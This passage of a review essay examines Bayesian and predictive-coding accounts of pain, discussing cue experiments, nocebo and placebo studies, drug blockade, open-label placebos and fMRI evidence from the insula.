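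This doesn't refute the precision claim, because the vague messages often failed to create vague expectations. When the prediction was too low, volunteers were about as certain after a vague message as after a precise one. When it was correct or too high, the vague message made them less certain, but only by about 0.6 standard deviations. And 12 of the 29 volunteers who answered a question about the messages thought they revealed little or nothing about the coming shock. However, Derksen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Pavy and colleagues that also found no consistent effect of uncertainty on pain.

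Camerone and colleagues measured confidence instead of trying to change it. They connected 60 volunteers to a sham device and told them it would reduce their pain, increase it or do nothing. Before each shock, the volunteers rated from 0 to 10 how much pain they expected and how confident they were. Every shock had the same strength relative to the volunteer's pain threshold.

Expectation predicted pain more strongly when confidence was high, as the formula implies. According to the published estimates, each extra point of expected pain went with 0.29 extra points of felt pain at a confidence of 2, and with 0.47 at a confidence of 8. But when Camerone and colleagues compared the model behind these estimates with a simpler one, in which confidence did not change the effect of expectation, the data were about nine times as probable under the simpler model.

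The apparent contradiction between these results probably comes from the wide prior that Camerone and colleagues used for the interaction. The prior had an SD of 5, although the effect itself was about 0.03, and the comparison penalises a model for allowing effects much larger than those that occur. A rough calculation suggests that an SD of 0.1 would have changed the odds from nine to one against the interaction to about five to one in favour. Their data therefore support the precision claim a little better than the comparison implies.

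Camerone and colleagues put more weight on their finding that the more confident volunteers were, the closer their pain came to what they had expected. The statistical evidence for this was overwhelming, but the finding supports the theory less than it seems to, because the shocks never changed. A volunteer who had noticed this would confidently expect the right amount of pain. Experience would then have moved the expectation towards the pain, whereas the theory predicts that the pain moves towards the expectation.

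A better experiment would change people's confidence in their expectations without changing the expectations themselves, perhaps by giving them control over the stimulus. *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* compares stimuli whose intensity volunteers choose for themselves with predictable and unpredictable ones, and attributes the effect of control to more precise expectations. But control could also make people feel safer, and if their expectations became lower as well as more precise, the two effects would be hard to separate.

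Overall, there is strong evidence for assimilation, but the evidence that assimilation depends on precision is mixed. The mixed evidence matters because, without a role for precision, the theory would only restate the fact that expectations influence pain.

### Expectations from the pain itself

People can form expectations about pain without a cue. Someone with a bad back can roughly predict how it will feel in a minute from how it has felt for the last hour. Mancini, Zhang and Seymour studied this kind of learning in *Computational and neural mechanisms of statistical pain learning* (2022). Their volunteers received changing sequences of weak and strong shocks, and predicted how likely each was in a way consistent with Bayesian inference. This shows that people can predict pain well, but not whether their predictions change what they feel.

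*Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* (Onysk, Gregory and colleagues, 2024) examined this question in 27 volunteers. Each received four sequences of 80 two-second heat stimuli, whose average intensity occasionally changed without warning. After each stimulus, volunteers either rated its intensity or predicted that of the next, and said how confident they were.

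The researchers then compared five models. One generated random answers. In two, volunteers learned from the sequence but felt each stimulus as it was, and in the other two, expectation also altered what they felt. The best model was a Kalman filter, which essentially applies the weighted average repeatedly. Each new estimate becomes the expectation for the next stimulus, and the weights change with the estimate's certainty. The main alternative corrected the expectation by a fixed fraction of each error and did not track uncertainty.

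In all four sequences, the models in which expectation altered perception fitted better than those in which it didn't. The Kalman filter fitted better than the competing model by a smaller margin, which was not significant in the two noisiest sequences. So the experiment provides good evidence that expectation affects perception even without cues, and weaker evidence that people track their uncertainty as a Bayesian would.

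This design avoids using a cue that could suggest an answer. But ratings could stay close to recent ones for reasons other than expectation. People may use their last answer as a reference point for the next, or their skin may still be warm from the previous stimulus.

Individuals also seem to differ a good deal in how they weigh the nerve signal against expectation. In *A novel computational approach to pain perception modelling within a Bayesian framework*, Drusko, Baumeister and colleagues (2023) paired a checkerboard image with shocks that 70 healthy volunteers could only just feel, and gradually made the shocks weaker and rarer. They estimated that 70% of the volunteers relied more on the nerve signal and 30% more on expectation. These proportions may not apply to ordinary pain, since expectation should have the most influence when a shock is barely noticeable.

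### When the cue is badly wrong

If people simply averaged the cue and the signal, a cue that is wrong by 6 points would move the rating three times as far as one that is wrong by 2. Hird, Charalambous and colleagues (2019), in *Boundary effects of expectation in human pain perception*, doubted that people do this. They argued that it would be dangerous for people to keep feeling what they expected when the sensory evidence was very different. For example, someone who isn't expecting a wasp sting still needs to notice it.

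They tested 31 volunteers, registered their analysis publicly, and repeated the experiment with another 30. Before each shock, volunteers saw a number on a screen that supposedly gave its intensity. This cue was correct on about half the trials. On the rest, the cue was 2 or 8, and the shock could be anywhere from 2 to 8. The table shows approximately how far the cue moved the ratings in the repeat experiment. I calculated these figures from the published equation, adjusting for the slightly low ratings volunteers gave even when the cue was correct.

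| Size of the mismatch | Shift when the shock was stronger than the cue | Shift when the shock was weaker than the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 points | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 points | 1.1 | 0.4 |

As the gap between cue and shock widened, the shift in pain ratings grew and then shrank when the shock was weaker than the cue indicated, and levelled off when it was stronger. In the original experiment, the shift for stronger shocks hardly levelled off, and Hird and colleagues describe the effect there as subtle. The results are therefore better evidence that the shift isn't strictly proportional to the gap than that people ignore the cue beyond a sharp limit.

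Hird and colleagues also point out a weakness in their design. The misleading cues were always 2 or 8, so the largest mismatches always involved the strongest or weakest shocks. A very strong shock draws attention, which alone might have reduced the cue's influence. They suggest keeping the shock the same and varying the cue.

Derksen and colleagues collected similar data from another 30 volunteers, after telling them that some predictions would be wrong. With a very painful shock, predictions that were 2, 4, 6 and 8 points too low reduced the ratings by 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 standard deviations. The shock was the same each time, so its strength can't explain why the effect stopped growing. But with so few people, the drop from 1.2 to 0.8 could be due to chance.

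Causal inference can explain these results. Someone who reads "No pain" and then receives a very painful shock should conclude that the message was unrelated to the shock, and stop averaging the two. Derksen and colleagues similarly suggest that a large discrepancy makes people quickly reconsider how reliable the cue is. They also mention that the volunteers may have revised their opinion of the cues from trial to trial, or that the signal from a strong shock may be so precise that it overrides the cue.

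The theory would have more trouble explaining contrast, in which pain moves away from what the person expected, so that a shock hurts more because the person expected a mild one. Neither averaging nor causal inference predicts this, since causal inference can at most reduce the cue's effect to zero. The intensity ratings in these experiments show little sign of contrast. Arntz and Hopmans (1998) likewise found that pain that was worse than predicted disrupted people more than correctly predicted pain, but didn't hurt more.

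Contrast does appear in how people feel about the pain. Derksen and colleagues asked their volunteers whether each shock left them relieved or disappointed. Shocks that were worse than predicted were disappointing, and the disappointment grew steadily with the size of the error, to more than two standard deviations. So a message that wrongly predicted a milder shock made the shock seem less intense but made people feel worse about it. Disappointment isn't the same as the unpleasantness of pain, which the volunteers didn't rate. But pain is by definition unpleasant as well as intense, so a model that predicts only its intensity is incomplete.

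### Could any result count against the model?

The causal-inference explanation is plausible, but it also illustrates the common complaint that Bayesian modellers can explain any result after seeing it. If a cue has a large effect, they can say that it created a precise expectation. If the effect is small, they can say that the expectation was vague, and if there is no effect, that the volunteer decided the cue and the pain had separate causes. If uncertainty makes pain worse, they can say that perhaps people take uncertainty as a sign of danger. Any of these explanations may be correct.

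Anchisi and Zanon quote the same complaint from Maloney and Zhang, who write that almost all Bayesian models of perception and action are built after the data are collected, when it isn't very difficult to produce one that fits. The problem gets worse as the theory is applied to more phenomena. Ramne and Sensinger (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Understanding the Impact of Prior Experiences on Pain*, describe placebo effects, nocebo effects, chronic pain and the spontaneous pain of nerve damage with one Bayesian approach. This breadth is attractive, but it shows only that the theory is consistent with all four, not that it would have predicted any of them, because a sufficiently adjustable model can also describe things that never happen.

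Experimenters can test the formula by measuring the precisions first and then predicting the ratings. They could find the precision of the signal from how much a volunteer's ratings of the same stimulus vary when there is no cue. Before each cued trial, the volunteer could say what range of pain they expect, which would give the mean and precision of the expectation. The formula would then have no free parameters to adjust. If a volunteer's pain moved just as far towards a vague expectation as towards a precise one with the same mean, that result would contradict the formula.

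(People may not be able to report the precision of an expectation accurately, since most of the supposed calculation is unconscious. A defender of the theory could appeal to this if the test failed. They would have to do so before the experiment for it to carry any weight.)

Beyond the colour experiment that Tabor and colleagues propose, causal inference predicts that cues should keep their influence at larger mismatches if the experimenter makes the stimulus more variable, because a large gap is less suspicious when the signal is hard to judge. In the earlier table, where cue and signal both had an SD of 10, the cue had most effect when it was about 20 points from the signal. With a signal SD of 20, the same calculation puts the maximum at about 30 points, so an experimenter can estimate the size of the shift before testing anyone. Hird and colleagues registered the shape of their curve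 in advance, but they didn't derive the position of its turning point from the precision of the shocks.

### Did the pain change, or only the rating?

All these experiments rely on what people report. A volunteer who gives a high rating after seeing a high-pain cue may have felt more pain. But they may also have felt the usual amount and used the cue to choose a number because they were unsure, or given the rating they thought the experimenter wanted. Derksen and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such response biases.

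The risk is especially high when the cue and the rating use the same terms. In Hird's experiment, the cue was a number, and volunteers then typed their rating on almost the same scale. In Derksen's, the predictions were labels from the rating scale itself. Seeing an 8 could raise a rating even if it didn't change the pain, just as an irrelevant number can influence people's estimates of a price. Colour cues avoid this particular problem, but volunteers can still work out what a colour is supposed to mean.

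Involuntary bodily responses might help, but so far they have been disappointing. Camerone and colleagues measured how much their volunteers sweated after each shock and found no sign that the suggestions about the device affected it, although the pain ratings changed. Derksen and colleagues measured fear by how strongly volunteers blinked at a sudden noise, and found no effect of the predictions either. A sceptic could take this as evidence that only the ratings changed. But the sweating declined as people got used to the shocks, which may have hidden an effect, and the blink recordings were usable in only 21 people.

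Signal-detection theory is a statistical way to separate sensitivity, which is how well people can tell two stimuli apart, from criterion, which is how readily they give a particular answer. Suppose that, without a cue, a volunteer calls 80% of strong shocks and 20% of weak ones "strong". After a high-pain cue, the figures rise to 90% and 35%. The volunteer says "strong" more often but is no better or worse at telling the shocks apart, so the criterion has moved while the sensitivity is the same.

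A change in criterion is compatible with a real change in pain. If the cue made every shock hurt more by the same amount, weak and strong shocks would be as easy to tell apart as before, and volunteers would call more of both "strong". The figures would be the same if the cue changed only their answers, so this kind of analysis can't distinguish the two.

Wiech, Vandekerckhove and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of prior information on pain involves biased perceptual decision-making*, analyzed response times with a drift-diffusion model. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates from a starting point between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person answers when it reaches one of them. A cue might move the starting point closer to the "strong" boundary before the shock arrives, or it might change the drift rate, which is how fast the evidence accumulates. Wiech and colleagues take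 a change in drift rate as a sign of altered sensory processing. Moving the starting point tends to produce fast mistakes, because less evidence is needed to reach the wrong answer. Changing the drift rate affects the timing of mistakes differently, so researchers can use the model to tell the two apart.

Volunteers had to decide as quickly as possible whether a shock was strong or weak. In one experiment with 34 people, one cue meant an 80% chance of a strong shock and another meant 50%. A second experiment with 22 people added a cue that meant 20%. In both, the cues moved the starting point towards the more likely answer but had no overall effect on the drift rate. Wiech and colleagues conclude that expectations mainly bias the decision about what one is feeling. However, when volunteers expected a weak shock and got a strong one, evidence accumulated faster, as though the unexpected shock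 stood out, and this "pop-out" effect is closer to contrast than to assimilation.

The result fits Bayes' rule, but it is a problem for the idea that cues work mainly by turning the nerve signal up or down. In a choice between two possibilities, a Bayesian with equally reliable evidence on every trial should move the starting point towards the more likely one. An 80% chance of a strong shock, for example, means starting with odds of four to one in favour of that answer. When Anchisi and Zanon applied their model to Wiech's experiment, they found that expectation changed the inference about the stimulus, and that this alone would make decisions easier or harder in roughly the way Wiech observed. They also ask whether the bias is part of how pain is modulated or affects a later judgement about it.

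The model also may not reliably separate the starting point from the drift rate. Vision researchers disagree about whether expectations affect one or both. Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024), in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, combined the model with brain recordings and found that expectations changed the drift rate but not the starting point. In *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making*, which used moving dots, the best model included both effects. These experiments didn't involve pain, so they don't directly contradict Wiech, but they suggest that the answer depends partly on the task and on which version of the model researchers fit.

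Wiech and colleagues distinguish a biased perceptual decision from a biased report, in which the answer no longer matches what the person felt. The distinction is important, but their method can't separate the two. A volunteer who has decided to press "strong" whenever in doubt after a high-pain cue would also start closer to that answer and make the same fast mistakes. The volunteers also only sorted shocks into strong and weak, and a person can be quicker to call a shock strong without feeling more pain.

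## Nocebo and placebo experiments: what false treatments do to pain

Most of the cues described so far told volunteers how strong the next stimulus would be. In placebo and nocebo experiments, people believe that a treatment is changing their pain. An experimenter might rub a plain cream on a volunteer's arm and say that it makes skin more sensitive to heat. (*The Nocebo Effect* traces the word "nocebo" to Kennedy, who used it in 1961 for the negative counterpart of a placebo reaction.) Researchers have also tried to block these effects with drugs, which provides evidence that pain ratings alone can't.

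### How experimenters induce the effect

*The Underestimated Significance of Conditioning in Placebo Hypoalgesia and Nocebo Hyperalgesia* describes three methods. One is verbal suggestion, in which the experimenter tells the volunteer what the treatment will do. *Learned Nocebo Effects on Cutaneous Sensations of Pain and Itch* (Thomaidou, Blythe and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of telling people that electrodes on their skin will help pain signals travel to the brain.

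With conditioning, the volunteer learns from experience. Anchisi and Zanon used this method, secretly weakening the shocks to make a sham device seem to relieve pain. To produce a nocebo effect, the experimenter secretly strengthens the stimulus whenever the device is on. In the test that follows, the stimuli are equally strong, and any remaining difference in the ratings is the nocebo effect.

In experiments that use observation, the volunteer watches another person, live or on video, who appears to feel more pain after receiving the treatment. *Understanding the factors driving socially-induced nocebo effects* (Tan, 2024) describes nocebo effects as spreading from person to person in this way. For example, a patient could develop one after watching another patient in a waiting room.

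### One experiment from start to finish

Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects*, combined suggestion with conditioning in 104 healthy volunteers. They first had each person rate 21 heat stimuli, to find the temperatures that person would rate at about 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. An electrode near the wrist then delivered a weak, painless current. They told the volunteers that the current would reduce pain, increase it or leave it unchanged, depending on its frequency, and that a green, red or yellow cross on a screen would show which effect to expect.

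In the training phase, volunteers usually saw green, yellow and red crosses 12 times each, and each cross was followed by 20 seconds of heat. The experimenters secretly set the heat to 40 after a green cross, 60 after a yellow one and 80 after a red one. In the test, each colour appeared ten times and the heat was always 60. A week later, 98 of the volunteers repeated the test without further training.

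| Phase | Reduction in pain after a green cross | Increase in pain after a red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with different temperatures | 23.2 | 33.1 |
| Test on the same day, with equal temperatures | 4.2 | 11.3 |
| Test a week later, with equal temperatures | 4.6 | 8.9 |

Both effects lasted a week, and the nocebo effect was larger in both tests. But the nocebo effect shrank by about a fifth during the week while the placebo effect didn't shrink, so the title's description of nocebo effects as "more persistent" is less clearly supported.

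The training was also unbalanced. The experimenters intended both differences to be 20 points, but volunteers rated the increase as much larger than the decrease. Kunkel and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and the nocebo effect was still stronger, though only narrowly in the second test.

The weighted average can also account for the unequal training. The volunteers had learned to expect about 33 points more pain after a red cross and felt about 11 more, so the expectation of harm had a weight of about a third on the first day. They had learned to expect 23 points less pain after a green cross and felt about 4 less, so the expectation of relief had a weight of just under a fifth. These weights would require the expectation of harm to be more than twice as precise as the expectation of relief, although volunteers learned both in the same session from the same procedure.

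Kunkel and colleagues suggest that people follow a "better safe than sorry" strategy, because missing a threat does more harm than a false alarm. In the decision-theory version of the model, however, this strategy should raise the ratings after all three colours, so the increase would largely cancel out when researchers subtract one rating from another. The strategy can explain the result only if the brain also treats warnings as more reliable than reassurances.

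The colours may have contributed too. Red always signalled more pain and green less, and Moseley and Arntz's experiment with coloured lights suggests that red can make a stimulus hurt more without any training. Kunkel and colleagues could have ruled this out by swapping the colours for half the volunteers.

Other evidence on the asymmetry is mixed. Kunkel and colleagues cite an experiment in which one session of conditioning produced a nocebo effect but no placebo effect, and others in which nocebo effects faded more slowly. But when Camerone and colleagues used suggestion alone, the nocebo suggestion increased pain by about 0.5 points and the placebo suggestion reduced it by about 0.7, with wide margins of error on both. Nocebo effects may form more easily and last longer than placebo effects mainly when people learn the expectations from experience.

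### How large nocebo effects are

Stein, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Moderators of nocebo effects in controlled experiments*, combined 105 experiments with 5,017 participants and found an average nocebo effect of 0.50 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.39 to 0.62. This figure covers other symptoms as well as pain. Suggestion and observation produced moderate effects of similar size, and conditioning produced large ones.

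Thomaidou and colleagues found that false treatments made laboratory pain slightly worse in healthy people. The average effect size was 0.71 when experimenters combined conditioning with suggestion, and 0.63 when they used suggestion alone. These effects amount to increases of about 0.8 and 0.7 points on a pain scale from 0 to 10.

Thomaidou and colleagues also examined why some experiments produced larger effects than others, and two of their results fit poorly with the Bayesian formula. A bigger gap between the stimuli in training should make people expect more pain, and more training should make that expectation more precise, so both should increase the nocebo effect. Neither was associated with a larger effect. However, the comparison covers only about 20 sets of results from experiments that differed in many other ways, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. Even the shortest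 training in the pain studies had six nocebo trials, which may have been enough for people to learn most of what they were going to learn.

There is less evidence from patients. Church, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, found 13 experiments but didn't average the results because the experiments measured such different things. In one, 83 people with chronic neck pain received treatment, and those led to expect little benefit showed no improvement in pain. In another, 152 people with chronic back pain had acupuncture, and an alarming briefing about side effects didn't significantly increase how many they reported. Church and colleagues conclude that patients can show strong nocebo responses, but few of the experiments reported effect sizes.

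### Conditioning without a word of suggestion

In most of these experiments, researchers tell people what to expect, so the results can't show whether learning works without a conscious expectation. In *Classical conditioning without verbal suggestions elicits placebo analgesia and nocebo hyperalgesia*, Bąbel, Bajcar and colleagues (2017) gave 42 women electric shocks, each after a blue or an orange light. They said nothing about the colours and used no cream or device. For 14 of the women, one colour came before a moderate shock and the other before a painless one. For another 14, one colour came before a moderate shock and the other before a stronger one. The remaining 14 received only moderate shocks.

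After 72 of these trials, all the women received 24 moderate shocks, 12 after each colour. The colour that had come before painless shocks reduced pain by 0.41 points on a scale from 0 to 10, from 3.55 to 3.14. The colour that had come before stronger shocks increased it by 0.35 points, from 2.63 to 2.98. In the control group the difference was 0.04 points. The effects are small but very consistent. The colours themselves can't explain them, because the experimenters varied which colour played which role.

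The women also rated how much pain they expected and how afraid they were. Neither rating predicted the size of the effects. Bąbel and colleagues suggest that conditioning may be a separate mechanism that doesn't need expectation, but the data are too weak to show this. On average, the women expected less pain after the placebo colour (by 0.29 points) and more after the nocebo colour (by 0.43 points), differences about as large as the change in pain. But these differences varied too much between people to be statistically significant. By the paper's calculation, the test of whether expectation predicted the nocebo effect had a power of 14%, so it would usually have missed a real relationship.

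A later study, *Nocebo hyperalgesia can be induced by classical conditioning without involvement of expectancy*, provides somewhat better evidence. It compared hidden and open conditioning, and only hidden conditioning produced a significant nocebo effect. If conscious expectation caused the effect, open conditioning should have been at least as effective.

Bąbel and colleagues acknowledge that none of this rules out unconscious expectation. A Bayesian can say the women's brains had learned what the lights meant even if the women couldn't have explained it.

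### Drugs that block the effect

Naloxone, an opioid blocker, has reduced placebo effects in some studies but not others. *Risk factors associated with nocebo effects*, which summarises earlier reviews, reports clear evidence that opioids contribute to placebo effects in healthy people and inconclusive evidence about dopamine. Cannabinoids may explain some of the cases in which naloxone did not reduce the effect. Zamfira and colleagues cite work by Benedetti and colleagues (2011) in which a non-opioid form of placebo pain relief depended on a cannabinoid receptor.

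Nocebo hyperalgesia seems to depend on another chemical, cholecystokinin. According to Zamfira and colleagues, it helps the descending pathways increase pain and counteracts the body's opioids. Much of the evidence again comes from Benedetti's group, which reported in 1997 that proglumide, a drug that blocks cholecystokinin, also blocks nocebo hyperalgesia. A year earlier, Benedetti had found that naloxone weakens placebo hypoalgesia and proglumide strengthens it, as expected if cholecystokinin normally counteracts the opioids.

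The drug results are good evidence against the idea that volunteers merely give the ratings they think the experimenter wants. Someone who rates a pain 4 instead of 5 to please the experimenter doesn't need opioids to do so. If he can't tell whether he has received naloxone or salt water, he has no reason to try less hard to please after naloxone.

This argument works only if naloxone doesn't change pain by itself. If it made heat hurt more, it would seem to cancel a placebo effect when it had only added pain. Experimenters can check this by giving the drug to people who have received no suggestion. The drug might also make people less eager to please, but then it should change their answers to questions unrelated to pain.

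However, the drugs don't show that the brain computes a posterior. If naloxone abolishes a placebo effect, opioid release is one of the steps between the treatment and the relief, but we learn little about what triggers it. The brain might release opioids automatically at the sight of a syringe, as a trained dog salivates at the sound of a bell, and naloxone would still abolish the relief.

Researchers could test the calculation with a drug experiment by predicting how much of the placebo effect the drug would remove. In the earlier example of Büchel and colleagues' proposal, naloxone made the expectation less precise and the placebo effect fell from 10 points to 4, a loss of 60%. If the signal has an SD of 20 instead of 10, the effect falls from 16 points to 10, a loss of under 40%. Naloxone should therefore remove a smaller share of the placebo effect when the signal is less precise. If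 opioids only reduced pain by a fixed amount, researchers would have no reason to expect this difference.

### Conditioned responses, anxiety and attention

Three other explanations of nocebo effects don't require the brain to weigh probabilities. A cue might set off a learned reaction automatically. Warnings might make people anxious, and anxiety might make pain worse, or warnings might make people focus more on the pain.

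| Explanation | When the nocebo effect should be largest | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian estimate | The expectation is precise and the signal is vague | A very precise signal, or good reason to think the cue is irrelevant |
| Conditioned response | The cue has often come before stronger pain | Never having experienced the cue and the pain together |
| Anxiety | The person is frightened, whatever the reason | Calming the person, even if they still expect more pain |
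| Attention | The person concentrates on the sensation | A demanding distraction |

A conditioned response can't be the whole explanation, because suggestion works on people who have never experienced the false treatment, but it may still explain experiments like Bąbel's. The two theories also overlap, since someone who has learned that an orange light comes before a strong shock has learned to predict the shock. A Bayesian can treat conditioning as one way that priors form. The theories disagree over whether the effect depends on precision, and few nocebo experiments have measured that.

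Some good evidence suggests that anxiety contributes to nocebo hyperalgesia. Zamfira and colleagues report that benzodiazepines, which reduce anxiety, weaken the effect, and that activating the body's stress systems strengthens it. Karacaoglu, Meijer and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Nocebo Hyperalgesia, Dispositional Optimism, and Trait Anxiety*, found larger nocebo effects in generally more anxious people. Kunkel and colleagues looked for the same relationship and didn't find it. In the study that compared hidden and open conditioning, the effect of hidden conditioning was statistically significant only in people with little fear of pain, although it wasn't significantly smaller in the others.

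Anxious people may also expect more pain, or expect it more firmly, so these correlations can't distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could instead frighten people about something unrelated, such as having to give a speech, while making clear that the heat will stay the same. The heat should then hurt more if anxiety explains nocebo effects, but not if they come from the brain's estimate of the heat's intensity, because fear of a speech isn't evidence about the heat.

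Attention produces the sharpest disagreement with the formula. If a warning simply makes people notice the heat more, concentrating on it should increase the nocebo effect. But concentrating might also make the signal more precise. In the earlier example, an expectation of 70 raised the pain from 50 to 60. If attention halves the SD of the signal, the pain drops to 54. On this version of the Bayesian account, paying close attention to the heat should weaken the nocebo effect. (If people pay attention to the warning instead, the expectation might become more precise, and the prediction would reverse.)

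Kunkel and colleagues began each trial with a quick reaction task to keep volunteers alert, so general lapses in attention probably don't explain their results. A red cross could still have made people concentrate on the heat. Rooney, in *Exploring the Contribution of Expectancy, Anxiety, and Attention to Nocebo Effects*, notes that researchers have done little research on such psychological factors.

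### Placebos that patients know about

Kaptchuk and others have given patients placebos openly, telling them that the treatment contains no active ingredient, and Zamfira and colleagues report that symptoms can improve anyway. Researchers had long assumed that placebos work only if patients think they are receiving a real treatment. The finding is a problem for any theory on which placebo effects come from a conscious expectation of relief. Someone who knows that a pill is a placebo seems to have no grounds for that expectation, and without it such a theory predicts no effect.

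One reply is that these patients have grounds for expecting relief. Zamfira and colleagues point out that researchers usually tell patients that placebos can help through conditioned responses and the mind's influence on the body. A patient can believe this and still believe the pill is inert. On their account, open-label placebos change the patient's prior without concealing anything.

Ongaro and Kaptchuk's theory offers a different reply. The predictions that matter in it belong to the brain's model of the body and needn't match the patient's stated expectations. Most people have often felt better after taking pills, so the brain may predict relief even if the patient doubts it, just as a visual illusion persists after someone has measured the lines. Zamfira and colleagues also use this theory to explain how relief might sustain itself. Once the brain adopts the hypothesis that the body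 is recovering, it interprets small, ordinary fluctuations in bodily sensations as signs of healing.

The two replies imply different results. An inert pill given without the explanation should do little if patients improve because the explanation convinces them. If they improve because their brains associate pills with relief, the explanation should matter less than their past experience with medicines. An experiment by Schafer, Colloca and Wager (2015), which Bąbel and colleagues cite, supports the role of past experience. After conditioning, the placebo effect continued even when the experimenters revealed that the treatment was fake. However, a conditioned response could persist without the brain predicting relief.

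Conscious expectation can explain a nocebo effect even when people know the treatment is fake. In an open-label experiment, Karacaoglu and colleagues told 83 women that a device sent no electrical signals and that they would be conditioned to expect more pain when it was "on". The researchers then pressed harder on the women's thumbnails whenever the device was on. In the test, they used the same light pressure whether the device was on or off, without warning the women. The women knew the device was a sham, but the conditioning had given them good reason to expect harder pressure when it was on.

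Open-label trials also have a weakness that ordinary placebo trials avoid, because patients know which group they are in. Patients who receive nothing may be disappointed, and those who receive the pills may want to be encouraging. The drug evidence doesn't settle whether these reactions matter in open-label trials, because it comes mainly from experiments that deceived people.

An unconscious prior also creates a problem for the theory, because researchers can't find out what it is by asking people. Before both tests, Kunkel and colleagues' volunteers said they expected more benefit from the green cross than harm from the red one, but the harm they went on to feel was greater than the benefit. Individual expectations also didn't correlate with individual effects, although expected relief helped predict the placebo effect in the second test once the researchers accounted for earlier experience.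 Kunkel and colleagues suggest that the wording of their questions may be to blame, since they asked how much the treatment would help or harm rather than how much pain people expected. They may be right, because Stein and colleagues found that the size of a nocebo effect does depend on how much people's expectations change.

If stated expectations turn out to matter little, Bayesians can estimate the prior from what happened in training, which the experimenter controls. They would then have to accept results like those of Thomaidou's comparison, in which a larger gap in training didn't go with a larger effect.

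### The real stimulus in nearly every experiment

Nearly all these experiments change the pain of a real stimulus. Kunkel's volunteers rated the pain of a hot probe on their arm at about 60, and 11 points higher after a red cross. Such results are direct evidence for the weak thesis, that expectation modulates pain. They support the strong thesis, that pain is the brain's estimate, only if we can extrapolate from a stimulus rated about 60 to no stimulus at all.

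That is a long extrapolation. An amplifier that increased every signal by about a fifth would also add 11 points at 60, but it would produce no pain without a signal. The weighted average would still give some pain without one, although causal inference could reduce it almost to nothing. The theories therefore make similar predictions for the stimuli experimenters normally use and differ most when there is no stimulus, a case they rarely test. Thomaidou and colleagues write that nocebo treatments make pain and itch worse but may not produce them without a stimulus, and that attempts to condition pain with no stimulus have had mixed results.

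## What brain and spinal cord recordings show

Recordings from the nervous system might show whether pain is an amplified signal or an estimate, even while a real stimulus is present. Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Some comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp.

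A brain area that registers only stimulus strength should respond equally to equal heat, whatever the person expected. In an area that works by predictive coding, a scanner should pick up the sum of a prediction and a prediction error. For example, a volunteer might get a cue that signals a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of painful heat, with the heat otherwise only warm. If painful heat counts as 1 and warm heat as 0, the prediction after the 25% cue is 0.25, and painful heat then produces an error of 0.75. The table assumes that warm heat produces no error in an area that deals with pain.

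| Heat received | After the 25% cue | After the 50% cue | After the 75% cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful, prediction and error weighted equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Painful, error weighted double | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Warm | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If expectation simply added to the response, the figures for painful heat would climb from left to right, as they do for warm heat.

### The front and the back of the insula

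Geuter, Boll and colleagues (2017), in *Functional dissociation of stimulus intensity encoding and predictive coding of pain*, ran essentially the experiment that Büchel and colleagues had proposed three years earlier. For each of 28 volunteers, they found one temperature that felt warm (45.0°C on average) and one that hurt (49.4°C). The volunteers learned what three cues meant, then received 192 short heat pulses on the forearm in the scanner. The researchers compared three models of the response: stimulus intensity alone, intensity plus expectation, and predictive coding.

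The insula is a fold of cortex hidden in the side of the brain. In its front part, the anterior insula, activity rose with the expectation of pain when the heat was only warm and fell with it when the heat was painful, as predictive coding implies if errors have more weight than predictions. Sweating and pupil size followed the same pattern, and those data were at least 400 times as probable under predictive coding as under either rival. The evidence from the anterior insula was weaker, though still strong on the right side, opposite the heated arm. On the left, it fell short of the researchers' threshold when they averaged over the whole region and compared predictive coding with intensity alone. The posterior insula and the neighbouring parietal operculum responded to the temperature, with no detectable effect of the cue.

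Geuter and colleagues estimated that errors contributed about twice as much as predictions to the anterior insula's response. A study of face perception had found the same ratio in a visual area, which they take as a hint of a general principle. But at this ratio, predictive coding is almost indistinguishable from "intensity plus surprise", a model in which the area makes no predictions about pain and responds only to painful heat and to surprise in either direction. Under that model, painful heat after the 25% cue would give 1 for the heat and 0.75 for the surprise, or 1.75 in total, and warm heat after the 75% cue would give 0.75. The values for all six combinations exactly match the bottom two rows of the table. Geuter and colleagues didn't include this model in their comparison. They did try other definitions of the error, including one that counts surprise in both directions, but every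 version kept the separate prediction.

The experiment also lacks the measurement that would connect these signals to pain. To save time, the volunteers judged only whether each pulse was painful, not how painful it was. The cue experiments suggest that a pulse should hurt more after the 75% cue, yet the anterior insula responded less. Predictive coding allows for this, since the error shrinks as the prediction improves, but it means that the size of the response in the anterior insula isn't a measure of how much the pulse hurt. An area whose activity was the posterior estimate should have responded more after high-pain cues in general, and Geuter and colleagues found no such area anywhere in the brain. (The cues may have had little effect on pain in this experiment. Volunteers classified 94% of the pulses correctly, and by the Bayesian formula such a clear signal leaves little room for expectation.)

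### Errors about pain or surprise about anything

If the anterior insula responds to surprise in general, it should also respond to surprising stimuli that aren't painful. Horing and Büchel (2022), in *The human insula processes both modality-independent and pain-selective learning signals*, tested this with 47 people, using painful heat and unpleasantly loud sounds, each at two intensities. Two abstract pictures predicted which of the four stimuli would follow. On each trial, participants chose the stimulus they expected, so the researchers knew when a prediction was wrong. The meaning of the pictures changed occasionally without warning, so participants kept making errors.

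The anterior insula responded similarly to mistakes about intensity for heat and for sound. It responded about as strongly when people expected a sound and got heat, or the reverse. Where this response peaked, activity didn't follow people's ratings of the stimuli. Horing and Büchel conclude that the anterior insula produces an unspecific surprise signal. This makes the "intensity plus surprise" reading of the 2017 experiment more plausible, though it doesn't rule out an additional prediction signal.

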